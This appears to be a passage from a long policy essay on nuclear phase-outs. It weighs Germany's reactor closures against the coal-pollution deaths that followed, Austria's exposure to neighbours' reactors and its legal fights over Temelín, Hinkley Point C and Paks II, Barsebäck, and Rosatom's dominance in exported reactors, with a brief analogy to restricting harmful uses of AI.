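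The economists used a random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on about 4.5 million observations to predict a plant's output from its circumstances, then ran it twice. The first run used the demand that fossil-fuel plants and imports actually had to meet after wind, solar and the remaining reactors had produced their share. The second run subtracted from that demand what the closed reactors would have produced, assuming they would have run at 80 per cent of capacity on average. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the closures.

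The economists tested the model on data they had held back from it. It explained 61 per cent of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93 per cent in their yearly averages, against 37 and 63 per cent for an ordinary linear regression. It therefore predicts a plant's yearly output much better than its hourly output, and the results depend mainly on the yearly predictions. The method's one real drawback, which the economists acknowledge, is that it cannot supply the usual margins of statistical error.

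The table compares their estimates with the simple change between 2010 and 2017, in terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours). The estimates are yearly averages from March 2011 to the end of 2017.

| Source | Change from 2010 to 2017 | Estimated yearly effect of the closures |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | −64.2 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | −10.4 | +28.5 |
| Lignite | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| Gas | +18.7 | +8.3 |
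| Oil | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| Hydro, wind and solar | +96.5 | 0 (by assumption) |
| Net imports | −30.0 | +10.2 |

In the simple comparison, generation from hard coal fell and Germany exported more electricity. But in the model, generation from hard coal was much higher with the closures than without them. The two kinds of coal replaced about 65 per cent of the lost nuclear output, net imports 19 per cent and gas 16 per cent. The term "net imports" is slightly misleading, because Germany sold more electricity than it bought in both scenarios. The closures reduced its yearly surplus from about 27 terawatt-hours to 17.

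So foreign producers replaced about a fifth of the lost generation, and German power plants replaced the rest. Some of those plants belonged to the same companies as the reactors. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that nuclear operating profits fell by $1.6 billion a year, while those of lignite and hard coal plants rose by about $0.7 billion combined. These gains may have softened the reactor owners' opposition to the exit.

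### Deaths from smoke and the risk of an accident

Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of the phase-out at $12.2 billion a year in 2017 prices. About $1.6 billion of this was the extra cost of running more expensive plants. German power plants also emitted 36.3 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, an increase of 13 per cent, which they value at $1.8 billion, assuming $50 of climate damage per tonne. Illness from air pollution added $0.2 billion. Premature deaths accounted for $8.7 billion, more than 70 per cent of the total.

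The economists estimated the deaths in two ways. The first took each plant's reported emissions and applied earlier estimates of the harm such emissions do around large European coal plants. This gave 1,142 additional deaths a year, about 905 of them from hard coal. The second used readings from the three pollution monitors nearest each plant to estimate how much air quality worsened when the plant ran more. It then applied results from a European health study to people living within 20 kilometres, who make up about 7.5 per cent of the population. This gave 493 deaths. The economists prefer the first figure because it covers more pollutants and accounts better for how pollution travels. The second probably misses deaths further downwind, but the gap between the two is a fair indication of how uncertain the toll is. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*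 notes that neither figure includes deaths abroad.

The money value of the deaths is more open to dispute than their number. The study values each life at $7.9 million, but using an OECD figure of about $3 million lowers the total cost to $6.4 billion a year. In the published version, which has the same title, Jarvis (2022) and his co-authors give a more cautious estimate of the social cost, €3 to €8 billion a year. They still find that coal and net imports replaced most of the nuclear output and that deaths from air pollution make up most of the cost.

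Against this, the working paper puts the exit's benefit from avoided accidents and waste at only $0.2 billion a year. Even ten times that benefit, well beyond most estimates, would be $2 billion. The earlier formula for the change in a country's own risk left out H, the new risk from whatever it uses instead. With H added, the change is −R(1 − sdk) + H. On the working paper's central figures, R, the risk removed, is about $0.2 billion a year and H, counting only domestic air pollution, is about $8.9 billion. Because H exceeds R, Germany's own risk rises even if no harm returns from abroad, so the values of s, d and k hardly matter.

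But an average may be the wrong way to judge a catastrophe. Perrow ranked technologies by how bad an accident could be, and a government that shares his concern might accept more deaths in ordinary years to rule out a disaster. Jarvis and colleagues tested how averse to disaster such a government would have to be. Assuming that the reactors would otherwise have run ten years longer, they put the cost of the exit at about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimate of Fukushima's cost is about $750 billion, so the exit would pay for itself on average only if Germany had a one-in-three chance of an accident that size during those years.

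The best available evidence suggests a far smaller chance of a major accident in Germany. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as large as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, counting all the world's reactors. Germany had less than 4 per cent of them. If its reactors were no safer than average, the chance was about 1 per cent over 21 years, using the pessimistic figure of 60 years. Wheatley and colleagues also warned that fear of nuclear accidents can hide the more scattered deaths from burning coal.

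Perrow's other test, whether the victims had any say in the risk, also does little to justify the exit. People living downwind of a coal plant are bystanders as much as those near a reactor. But nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant, which may help explain why 81 per cent of Germans still supported the exit in a 2015 survey.

### How much credit the exit deserves for wind and solar power

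The estimates assume that Germany would have built as many wind and solar plants if it had kept its reactors. Many supporters of the exit reject that assumption. They see the nuclear exit and the growth of renewables as parts of one policy, the Energiewende (energy transition), which grew out of the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s and the rise of the Greens. Rainer Baake, who helped draft the first exit law, told Clean Energy Wire that the government created the Renewable Energy Act of 2000 alongside the nuclear exit, partly to prevent an unwanted effect of the closures. The act guaranteed fixed payments to producers of renewable electricity and gave them priority on the grid.

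Jarvis and colleagues tested a modest version of this argument. After Fukushima the government raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30 to 35 per cent of electricity, an increase of about 30 terawatt-hours a year. Crediting all of that increase to the exit lowers its estimated cost from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. They also give a reason to doubt that the closures attracted much new investment. The closures raised the market price of electricity, but renewable producers had little to gain because they were paid guaranteed prices.

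The closed reactors would have produced about 53 terawatt-hours a year. If renewables grew evenly between 2010 and 2017, their output averaged about 55 terawatt-hours a year above its 2010 level. Renewables therefore cancelled out the lost nuclear output only if the 2011 decision to close the reactors caused almost all of that growth. This is very hard to believe, because the Renewable Energy Act was already eleven years old, and in 2010 Merkel's government had set ambitious targets for renewables while extending the life of the reactors.

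Baake's argument is stronger if the exit means the whole political project that began in 1998. Without the movement against nuclear power, Germany might not have passed the Renewable Energy Act when it did, and coal might have kept a larger share. But this counterfactual changes two decades of politics, so no power-plant model can test it. It also offers little guidance to a government that already has both reactors and support for renewables, because such a government can keep both, as Merkel's did for a few months.

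Gawel and Strunz, in *Why Germany’s decision to phase out nuclear power is smart economics*, argue that replacing both nuclear power and fossil fuels with renewables is feasible and makes economic sense in the long term. They may be right, but their argument doesn't settle which to phase out first. Germany shut its last reactor in 2023 and plans to stop using coal by 2038, according to Agora Energiewende, a Berlin think tank. Phasing out coal before nuclear power would have avoided many of the deaths that coal causes in the meantime.

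Critics of the exit can also choose a convenient counterfactual. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues for the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, assumes that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost output and gas the rest, with nothing from imports. An earlier edition, *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?*, puts the resulting emissions at 730 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for about 800 terawatt-hours, or roughly 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The figures of Jarvis and colleagues imply about 0.7, partly because they count no emissions from foreign plants. The 2026 edition raises the total to 950 million tonnes by March 2026 and estimates 24,000 premature deaths. Together, the two editions imply nearly 100 million additional tonnes a year since the end of 2023, while Germany's total emissions in 2025 were around 650 million.

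In 2023 and 2024 Germany generated less electricity from coal than in 2022, and it changed from a net exporter of electricity to a net importer. Supporters of the phase-out can cite the first fact and critics the second, but, as with the earlier years, neither shows what the last three reactors would have displaced. As coal generation shrinks, a reactor kept running would increasingly replace gas or imports, so WePlanet's assumption that it would replace almost only coal becomes harder to defend.

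The two sides disagree mostly about what Germany would have built and burned if it had kept its reactors. They can also disagree about some facts, such as how many deaths a tonne of pollution causes, but they have little reason to disagree about how much electricity each source produced. For the closures between 2011 and 2017, I think the best available answer is the estimate by Jarvis and colleagues, with the lower costs from the published version. The closures would have to have increased renewables by an implausibly large amount to remove the extra coal burning altogether.

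### Regret without a restart

The current government considers the exit a mistake but is not reversing it. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called it "a serious strategic mistake" and said that Germany lacked generating capacity, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany’s shut down of nuclear plants a ‘huge mistake’, says Merz* (2026). *Merzi sõnul oli tuumajaamade sulgemine suur viga*, from the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, describes a restart as very unlikely because of the cost and the technical and regulatory obstacles.

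Some former plant managers and nuclear experts are more hopeful. In June they wrote to the government that reactivating reactors was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The former plant owners E.ON and RWE still hold a stake in the nuclear fuel company Urenco, but the phase-out has made it useless to them, according to taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026). The federal government reportedly wants to buy into Urenco, partly for military purposes.

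Meanwhile the government is turning to fossil fuels for backup. n-tv's *Koalition ebnet Weg für neue Gaskraftwerke* (2026) reported that in July the governing parties improved the incentives for companies to build gas plants that can run when there is no sun or wind, at a cost to electricity customers. In November the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, planned to bring coal and oil plants back from reserve temporarily, according to *Reiche will Reserve-Kohlekraftwerke befristet zurückholen* (2026). The nuclear exit only partly explains these plans. A country that is also giving up coal would need some backup for windless nights even with its reactors running, but it would need less, and Germany can no longer switch its reactors back on at short notice.

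## Nuclear-free countries beside their neighbours' reactors

Austria had no working nuclear power plant in April 1986, yet the Chernobyl accident contaminated it more heavily than almost any other country outside the Soviet Union. *Der Reaktorunfall von Tschernobyl* (Manfred Ditto, 2026), a report published by the Austrian environment ministry, traces the contamination to air that left the burning reactor at about two in the morning on 27 April, crossed Poland and Czechoslovakia, and reached Lower Austria around noon on 29 April. Rain then washed radioactive particles out of the air. Vienna had the highest concentrations in the air but very little rain, so much less settled on the ground there than in the rainier area between Salzburg and Linz.

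Caesium-137, which takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, is the usual measure of lasting contamination. After the Chernobyl accident, Austrian soil held an average of 21 kilobecquerels of it per square metre (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). About 18.7 came from the accident and the rest from nuclear weapons tests. The most contaminated places had just under 200. In the Soviet Union, residents had a right to resettlement where the level was 185 or more.

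The damage to health was much smaller than these figures might suggest. The authorities banned the sale of green vegetables, kept cows off fresh grass and reserved the least contaminated milk for drinking. According to Ditto, the food measures cut people's doses by a third to a half. The average Austrian received about 1 millisievert in total from the accident, roughly a quarter of the yearly dose from natural sources. If the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose even at such low levels, the accident will cause about 400 cancers in Austria over several decades. Doctors there registered 1.4 million cancers between 1990 and 2024, so no statistical study could confirm or rule out the extra 400. Contamination in farm products has returned to its earlier level, but game and wild mushrooms can still exceed the legal limit, according to *Caesium-137 in Austria's environment*, a page from the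 national food safety agency, AGES.

### The odds of another accident

Six nuclear plants stand within about 200 kilometres of Austria's eastern half: Temelín and Dukovany in the Czech Republic, Bohunice and Mochovce in Slovakia, Paks in Hungary and Krško in Slovenia. *flexRISK* (Seibert, Arnold and colleagues, 2013) estimated how often severe accidents at these and other plants would contaminate each part of Europe. An Austrian public fund paid for the project, whose stated aims included supporting Austria's efforts to make foreign reactors safer.

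For each reactor, the researchers chose one severe accident that would release a lot of radioactive material and was not too improbable. They took its size and frequency from published safety studies where they could, and otherwise from similar reactors or expert judgement. They then used a computer model to simulate the release in 2,788 real weather situations from 1995 and 2000–2009. Suppose the accident has a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening each year, and the fallout exceeds a given limit at some place in 20 per cent of the weather situations. The yearly risk that this reactor causes fallout above the limit there is then 1 in 250,000. Adding the risks from all the reactors gives the total risk for that place.

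Seibert and colleagues found that a severe accident at a neighbouring plant would exceed Austrian limits on Austrian territory in 5 to 25 per cent of weather situations. One of these limits was a dose of 10 millisieverts to an infant's thyroid within a week, the level at which Austria recommends iodine tablets for children. Once they included the probability of an accident, the yearly risk of exceeding this limit was around 1 in 100,000 in the more exposed parts of central and eastern Europe. Eastern Austria also had a relatively high risk. Czech reactors contributed most to Austria's total risk, followed by Slovak and Hungarian ones.

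These figures allow a rough estimate of how much risk Austria's exit left in place, assuming that eastern Austria faces a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 from abroad. If the abandoned plant at Zwentendorf had a 1 in a million chance of a severe accident each year, it could have added at most a tenth to that risk, even if the wind always blew towards eastern Austria. If its chance was 1 in 100,000, it could have doubled the risk. On these assumptions, the exit left between half and nine tenths of the danger in place. It did more to prevent very heavy contamination, because such contamination mostly stays within a few hundred kilometres of a reactor and Zwentendorf is only about 40 kilometres from Vienna.

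The accident frequencies are the weakest part of the calculation, and Seibert and colleagues claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy for them. They assumed one large release in about 42,000 years of operation for the worst reactors and one in a billion years for the best. But at least four reactors, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, had large releases within roughly 10,000 reactor-years, which the researchers take as a hint that their frequencies may be too low. Austria's experience also suggests this. The flexRISK maps give even the most exposed parts of Europe only about a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of receiving more than 5 kilobecquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, yet Chernobyl added almost four times that amount, on average, across Austria in 1986.

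PreventionWeb's *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* gives a far higher estimate, that western Europe would receive more than 40 kilobecquerels per square metre about once in 50 years. Seibert and colleagues criticise that study for assuming the same accident frequency for every reactor. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, so neither gives a government a reliable yearly probability. The flexRISK figures on weather are more trustworthy because they do not depend on how often accidents happen.

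The reactors around Austria have also changed since the study. It described Germany's closure of the Isar 1 reactor in 2011 as removing a major source of risk for Austria, and listed Isar 2, Neckarwestheim 2 and Gundremmingen among the plants that still needed attention. Germany has since closed those too, but Slovakia started a third reactor at Mochovce in 2023. Austria still has to prepare for an accident abroad, so it keeps iodine tablets in schools and kindergartens, and AGES has laboratories that can test up to 600 samples a day in an emergency.

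### Bargaining over Temelín

Austria had its best chance to influence a neighbour's reactors when the Czech Republic wanted to join the European Union, because every existing member had to approve its entry. The first reactor at Temelín, about 60 kilometres from the border, started up in October 2000, and Austrian protesters blocked border crossings. That December the Czech prime minister, Miloš Zeman, and the Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, met in the Austrian town of Melk, with the European Commission mediating. In the Melk Protocol the Czech side agreed to share information about the plant, discuss its safety with Austrian experts and assess its environmental impact. A second agreement, reached in Brussels in November 2001, set out further safety measures, and Austria stopped holding up the energy part of the membership talks.

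In January 2002 about 915,000 Austrians signed a petition calling for a veto on Czech EU membership unless Temelín closed. The government did not use its veto, the Czech Republic joined in 2004, and both Temelín reactors went into service. Austria had obtained information and some safety improvements, but it could no longer threaten to veto Czech membership.

Slovakia had to concede more. A protocol to its 2003 accession treaty committed it to closing the two older reactors then running at Bohunice, which it did in 2006 and 2008. The EU as a whole had demanded the closures because it considered their design too costly to upgrade to an acceptable standard. It thought Temelín could meet the standard, so Austria was nearly alone in wanting that plant closed.

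### Environmental assessments and lawsuits

Under the 1991 Espoo Convention, a government that plans a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border must notify the countries affected, let their citizens comment, consult their governments and take the results into account. That government still makes the final decision. Austria had used a similar procedure before the convention took effect in 1997. A publication list from the Vienna university BOKU includes the Austrian government's 1995 comments on Slovakia's Mochovce nuclear plant, where the first reactor started in 1998.

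The convention also relies on the country building a plant to recognise that harm could cross the border. Britain decided that its planned Hinkley Point C plant, about 1,000 kilometres from Austria, was unlikely to cause such harm, and did not notify other countries. Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, disagreed. Its report *Hinkley Point C* used the flexRISK simulations and concluded that a release of caesium-137 a little over 60 per cent as large as Chernobyl's would contaminate Austria considerably. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain should have notified countries that might be affected, but construction went ahead.

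Austria also tried to stop new reactors by challenging their funding. EU governments need the Commission's approval for most subsidies, and few companies will build a reactor without state support. In 2014 the Commission approved British aid for Hinkley Point C, including a guaranteed electricity price for 35 years. Austria sued and lost, first in the EU's General Court in 2018 and then in the Court of Justice on 22 September 2020. The Court of Justice held that such aid need not serve an aim shared by the whole EU, and that countries may choose nuclear power as part of their energy supply. The British subsidy stood, and other governments could plan their own with more confidence. But the Court also held that the Commission could not approve aid for an activity that broke EU environmental law, which gave later challengers an argument they could use.

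Austria won its next case, which concerned Hungary's plan to build two new reactors at Paks, a project known as Paks II. Hungary had given the contract to a Russian company without inviting other bids. Russia agreed to lend most of the money, according to World Nuclear News' *European court annuls EC decision to approve Paks II aid*. The Commission approved Hungary's aid for the project in 2017, and the General Court rejected Austria's challenge in 2022. On 11 September 2025 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the approval. The court said the Commission should have checked whether the contract complied with EU rules on public purchasing, as well as the rules on state aid.

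The ruling annulled the approval of Hungary's aid but did not forbid the reactors. In its commentary *The EU Court strikes down state aid for Paks II* (2025), the campaign group Joint Project expects the Commission to open a new approval procedure in which it can no longer ignore the missing tender. The group says the project is already a decade late and much more expensive than the 2014 contracts provided. Further delay would postpone the new reactors' risk to Austria. But the judgment was based on how Hungary had chosen its builder, a fault that a new tender or a better legal justification might fix, and it did not affect the four reactors already running at Paks.

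### Did Denmark close Barsebäck?

Denmark has no nuclear power plants, but Sweden built one at Barsebäck, only 20 kilometres from Copenhagen across the Öresund strait. According to Padovani (2022) in *Climate Round-Up*, the Danish government campaigned for decades to have it closed. In *Barsebäck Nuclear Power Plant, Sweden*, the photographer Alastair Wiper repeats the common claim that the plant closed partly because of Danish pressure, and adds that it supplied Denmark with cheap electricity.

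The timing gives little support to this claim. The two reactors started in 1975 and 1977, and by Wiper's account Denmark objected throughout their lives, so its objections cannot explain why Sweden acted when it did. Swedish politics explains the timing better. Sweden decided in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden*, and in 1997 its government set closing dates for both reactors. The owner, Sydkraft, challenged the decision and complained to the European Commission, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden Appendix 1*. The reactors closed in 1999 and 2005, after the Swedish state had agreed to compensation. Power Technology puts the original estimate for the first reactor alone at 3.3 billion kronor. The Swedish government is unlikely to have accepted that cost and a long legal dispute only to please Denmark.

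But the phase-out does not explain why Sweden began with Barsebäck. Sweden's oldest commercial reactor, Oskarshamn 1, had been running since 1972 and stayed open until 2017. Barsebäck probably closed first because of its location, and its closeness to Copenhagen was a large part of the problem. Swedes had their own reason to worry, since Malmö is only 30 kilometres away. Danish pressure may well have helped to make Barsebäck the first to close, but there is little sign that it caused the phase-out. Records of what Swedish ministers said to each other in 1997 would be better evidence of Danish influence than the order of the closures.

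Denmark's relief may also be temporary. Sweden repealed its phase-out policy in 2010, and in 2022 Barsebäck's owner, Uniper, was considering a new plant nearby. In October 2025, local politicians were looking into a new reactor at Barsebäck, according to DK Havenergi's *Swedish politicians consider possible new nuclear power plant in Barsebäck* (2025).

### How far the harm travels

A neighbour's reactor is less dangerous than a reactor at home in one important respect, because fallout thins with distance. Seibert and colleagues calculated the effect for Tihange 1 in Belgium, where mountains have little influence on the wind. After a severe accident there, an infant 90 kilometres away would have a 10 per cent chance of receiving more than 10 millisieverts to the thyroid. At 800 kilometres the chance would be 1 per cent. The chance of receiving more than 100 millisieverts would be 10 per cent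 at 45 kilometres and 1 per cent at 200 kilometres. (The project's own conclusions give longer distances, so these are rough figures.) Mountains can also protect a country. The risk of very heavy contamination is at least ten times higher on the northern edge of the Alps than over their centre and south. When the researchers modelled Swiss reactors, Switzerland itself faced the highest risk, with parts of Germany close behind. The cross-border share of the harm is therefore usually well below 1, and a country that runs reactors has strong reasons of its own to keep them safe.

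Distance and wind do not protect a country from harmful uses of AI as they can from a reactor accident. Software can be copied anywhere, a cyberattack can hit a hospital on another continent as easily as one next door, and an autonomous weapon does damage wherever its owner sends it. For a country that gives up these uses, the cross-border share depends mostly on whom its rivals choose to attack, and it could come close to 1. An attacker also has less reason to be careful than a reactor's owner, because it expects most of the harm to fall on someone else.

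## Who builds reactors now: Western retreat and Rosatom's exports

A country that gives up nuclear power stops buying reactors, and its companies may stop building them for export. If a less careful builder wins their foreign customers, the country has made reactors elsewhere more dangerous. The obvious candidate is Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, which builds most exported reactors.

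### Two countries start almost every reactor

The *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, a yearly survey led by the nuclear-sceptical analyst Mycle Schneider, counted 73 reactors under construction on 1 July 2026. Rosatom was building 28 of them, 21 outside Russia, according to dpa-AFX's *Untersuchung* (2026). The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that China had 37 on its own territory. HumanProgress, citing data from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave China's number as 36, just over 49 per cent of the world total. According to the German reactor safety institute GRS, the counts differ partly because governments report their own figures to the IAEA, sometimes late.

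China's and Russia's lead is even greater among recent starts. Schneider, Hazemann and colleagues (2026), in *The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025*, give figures for the 51 reactors begun between 2020 and 2025, which divide by builder as follows:

| Builder | Reactors begun | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 32 | 31 in China, 1 in Pakistan |
| Russian companies | 18 | 14 in Egypt, India, Turkey and Russia, 4 in China |
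| South Korean companies | 1 | South Korea |

No Western company appears in the table. Over the past decade, 94 per cent of the reactors started worldwide had a Chinese or Russian design, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026*.

In *Benefits of Russian Nuclear Power Technology* (2025), Rosatom claims about 90 per cent of the global market for new reactors. *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* (2026), a commentary from the Warsaw think tank OSW, disputes this because Rosatom had agreements for only 22 reactors abroad, while 60 to 70 were being built worldwide. Both are nearly right, but they describe different markets. At the start of 2026, Russia was building 20 reactors abroad, France two in Britain and China one in Pakistan, so Russia's share of exported reactors was about 87 per cent. Its share of all reactors under construction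 that July, including those in Russia, was 38 per cent.

Little of China's reactor construction can count as displacement, because Chinese companies build almost entirely for Chinese customers, who would have needed electricity whatever Germany or Italy decided. Any work that passed from Western builders to others must be among the exports, which Rosatom dominates.

### Why Western companies stopped building

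Western reactor building was in trouble before most countries turned against it. American utilities cancelled nearly all the reactors they had ordered after 1973, and from 1978 they ordered no more for about three decades. The slump had already begun when the Three Mile Island accident worsened it in 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected, and construction and borrowing were becoming more expensive.

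A revival in the 2000s also went badly in Finland, France and the United States, none of which had banned nuclear power. Framatome and Siemens began building Olkiluoto 3 in Finland in 2005 and promised to finish it in 2009, but it entered regular service only in 2023. At Flamanville in France, the state utility EDF took 17 years to build a reactor it had planned to finish in five. In the United States, losses on four reactors drove Westinghouse into bankruptcy in 2017, and the owners of the two in South Carolina abandoned them after spending about $9 billion. A later American project to build small reactors designed by NuScale ended in 2023 because its expected costs had risen sharply, even though the federal government had promised up to $1.4 billion.

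The bans did remove some customers, since Italy and Austria dropped plans for ten more reactors between them. Germany's exit law also prohibited new reactors, but no company had started one there since 1982.

Siemens is the best example of a ban removing a reactor builder. In September 2011 its chief executive announced that the company would stop building nuclear plants, citing Germany's decision to leave nuclear power as a reason. But Siemens had decided in 2009 to leave its French joint venture and had been planning a new one with Rosatom, which it cancelled when it withdrew in 2011. Germany's exit therefore deprived Rosatom of a planned partner as well as removing a possible competitor.

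Economics seems to explain most of the Western retreat, and the bans a small part of it. Builders need steady orders to keep their skilled workers and suppliers, so each country that gave up nuclear power probably made new reactors somewhat more expensive for those that stayed. But even builders in France and the United States, which had the largest home markets in the West, stopped finishing reactors on time.

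### What Rosatom sells

Rosatom offers buyers financing, usually under an agreement between governments. Russia is lending Egypt 85 per cent of the cost of its El Dabaa plant, and Hungary €10 billion of the €12.5 billion for Paks II, according to bne IntelliNews. Russian loans also cover 90 per cent of the $12.65 billion Rooppur plant in Bangladesh, according to *The Geopolitics of Russia’s Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Western companies typically need the host country to share the financing.

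Cheap credit matters because a reactor costs a great deal to build and little to run. At illustrative interest rates, a buyer who repays $10 billion over 20 years owes about $670 million a year at 3 per cent, but about $1,020 million at 8 per cent. A Western builder could therefore offer a somewhat cheaper reactor and still lose the contract. The Russian state pays for this advantage by providing most of the capital without any guarantee of a positive return.

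Rosatom's subsidiaries then design and build the plant. A Western competitor has to assemble a consortium for the same work, which makes the project slower and more complicated. Rosatom trains the local staff, helps operate the reactor and supplies its fuel, often under a long-term contract. It can also take spent fuel back to Russia, which appeals to countries with nowhere to put it. Buyers with their own nuclear industry take much less of the package. China pays for its four Russian reactors itself, makes their fuel under licence and has Rosatom build only the part of each plant that houses the reactor.

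At Akkuyu, on Turkey's southern coast, Rosatom goes further and owns the plant. Under a 2010 agreement, it pays for four reactors, builds them, runs them and sells the electricity, partly at a guaranteed price. This spares Turkey the construction bill and most of the financial risk but limits Turkish control. Rosatom replaced a Turkish construction company with a Russian one, and Russia decides whether anyone else may buy shares. The first reactor was due in 2023, but in June 2026 Rosatom planned to load its fuel that autumn, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Akkuyu NPP’s Unit 1 launch set for fall 2026* (2026).

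### Dependence, and why sanctions mostly spared the company

These arrangements tie buyers to Russia for decades, some much more tightly than others. If Rosatom completed all its planned projects, its reactors would supply about 42 per cent of Hungary's electricity by 2040 but less than 1 per cent of China's. Russia could put pressure on a country in Hungary's position through an unexplained breakdown, a late fuel delivery, debts, or the personal contacts formed through a huge state contract.

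From 2021 the Kremlin stopped natural gas deliveries to put pressure on Western customers, but so far it has not done the same with nuclear fuel. OSW thinks this has helped Rosatom keep its reputation as a reliable partner. Buyers can change fuel suppliers, but slowly. Ukraine took more than a decade to switch from Russian to American fuel. The Czech utility CEZ and Hungary's existing Paks plant have since signed contracts with Western suppliers. Russian loans and Russian-owned plants are harder to replace than Russian fuel.

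Western countries depend on Rosatom too, which is the main reason they have not imposed strong sanctions on it. In 2024 its subsidiaries provided about 15 per cent of the enriched uranium delivered to the European Union and met 20 per cent of American demand. Sanctions on Rosatom would also hurt Russia less than those on oil and gas. Sebastian Stier, who wrote about Russia's nuclear ties for the Status Report, told DW that the nuclear business is "not nearly as big". In June 2024 Hungary also obtained a full exemption from sanctions for Paks II in return for dropping its opposition to EU restrictions on Russian liquefied gas.

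The United States banned Russian enriched uranium from August 2024 but allowed waivers until the end of 2027. Other sanctions have affected Rosatom indirectly, through banks, ships and parts. After American sanctions froze $2 billion meant for Akkuyu, Turkey persuaded Washington to exempt the project. Finland cancelled its Russian reactor at Hanhikivi in May 2022, before construction started. Dmitry Gorchakov, another Status Report author, said at the report's launch in Istanbul that Rosatom's foreign revenue fell in 2025 for the first time in ten years (*Rapora göre güneş 2025'te nükleeri geçti*, 2026).

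Germany's caution changed who supplied electrical equipment to the Akkuyu plant but did not stop the project. Siemens Energy had applied for a German export permit to supply important electrical equipment, and the government took so long over it that Rosatom bought replacements from China.

### Is Rosatom a less careful builder?

Rosatom's main export model, the VVER-1200, is a different design from the Chernobyl reactor, which had no full containment building. The VVER-1200 has a double containment, a structure under the reactor to catch a melted core, and systems that can remove heat without electricity. The French reactor at Flamanville also has a double containment and a core catcher, while Westinghouse's AP1000 relies on keeping a melted core inside the reactor vessel. On paper, the VVER-1200 is not obviously inferior to either.

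Neither side has a clearly better construction record. In Belarus in 2016, workers let a reactor vessel slip while lifting it. Rosatom said the vessel was undamaged, but Belarus insisted on a new one. At Akkuyu, Turkish newspapers reported in 2019 that cracked concrete under the first reactor had to be laid again. But inspectors at Olkiluoto also found poor concrete, and in 2015 the French regulator disclosed that parts of Flamanville's reactor vessel contained too much carbon, which can make steel brittle. The number of known faults is a poor basis for comparing the builders, because it also rises with how strictly a regulator inspects and how much it publishes.

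The country where Rosatom builds may matter more for safety than Rosatom itself. Its Finnish customer applied for a licence to build at Hanhikivi in 2015. Partly because the safety documents were incomplete, the customer still had no licence when it cancelled the contract nearly seven years later. Turkey, Bangladesh and Egypt are building their first nuclear plants, so their regulators have much less experience than Finland's. The three countries also have strong political reasons to finish the projects. A Western company building there would deal with the same regulators, although it might bring stricter habits from home.

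The accident record cannot settle the question either. Suppose a good design has an average of one severe accident in 100,000 years of operation and a bad design has ten. A hundred reactors of the bad design running for ten years would have only about a 10 per cent chance of a severe accident. The first VVER-1200 entered commercial operation in 2017, so the design could have had no severe accidents so far even if it were ten times as dangerous as its competitors. Better evidence would come from comparing how different regulators judged the same design, including what faults they found during construction and how the builder corrected them.

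Russia requires less of its reactor buyers than the United States does to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but taking back spent fuel partly compensates. Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules normally require buyers to accept international inspection of all their nuclear material. American law also requires buyers to get consent before they enrich or reprocess material that America has supplied. The United Arab Emirates went further in its 2009 agreement with Washington and gave up both activities. Russia does not usually require buyers to give them up. But if the spent fuel goes back to Russia, the buyer has less material from which to extract plutonium. Russia made returning the spent fuel a condition of supplying Iran's Bushehr reactor with fuel.

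At Bushehr, a Russian builder replaced a Western one. A Siemens subsidiary began the plant in the 1970s and left after Iran's 1979 revolution, and Russia agreed in 1995 to finish it. American pressure kept Germany from returning to the project, while Russia was willing to work for a government that the West distrusted. The change was not caused by a ban on nuclear power at home.

Rosatom's conduct in Ukraine is the most serious evidence against it. It took part in the unlawful takeover of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces have occupied since March 2022 and turned into a military position. A drone strike damaged the turbine hall of the sixth reactor there on 30 May 2026. Rosatom's role there is little guide to the quality of a reactor it builds in Egypt, but it shows that the company will accept grave nuclear risks when the Russian state wants it to. A buyer who fears war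 with Russia or one of its allies has good reason to count that willingness against Rosatom.

The evidence does not show that k, the new builder's relative risk in the earlier formula, is much above 1 for the reactor design itself. k is probably higher when a plant in an inexperienced country with a weak regulator is compared with one in Finland or France, but a French-built plant in Egypt might have had much the same problem.

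### Would buyers have chosen Russia anyway?

Many of Rosatom's customers would probably have chosen it even if no European country had left nuclear power. Turkey invited bids for Akkuyu in 2008, three years before Fukushima, when Western companies were still promising a nuclear revival. The only offer came from a consortium led by a Rosatom subsidiary. Bangladesh and Egypt needed more credit than Western builders usually offered. In Kazakhstan, EDF and a South Korean company competed for recent contracts, but the government chose Rosatom for the first plant and the Chinese company CNNC to lead two more projects.

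Siddi and Silvan's *Nuclear energy and international relations* relates Rosatom's success to the West's loss of competitiveness and to growing demand in China and the Global South. This explanation fits the sequence of events better than the idea that bans handed the market to Russia. It also implies that only reactors Rosatom would not have built without the Western bans should count as displaced. If Rosatom builds 20 reactors abroad but would have built 18 of them anyway, only two count. Nobody can give the true number, but Akkuyu and Kazakhstan suggest that it is small.

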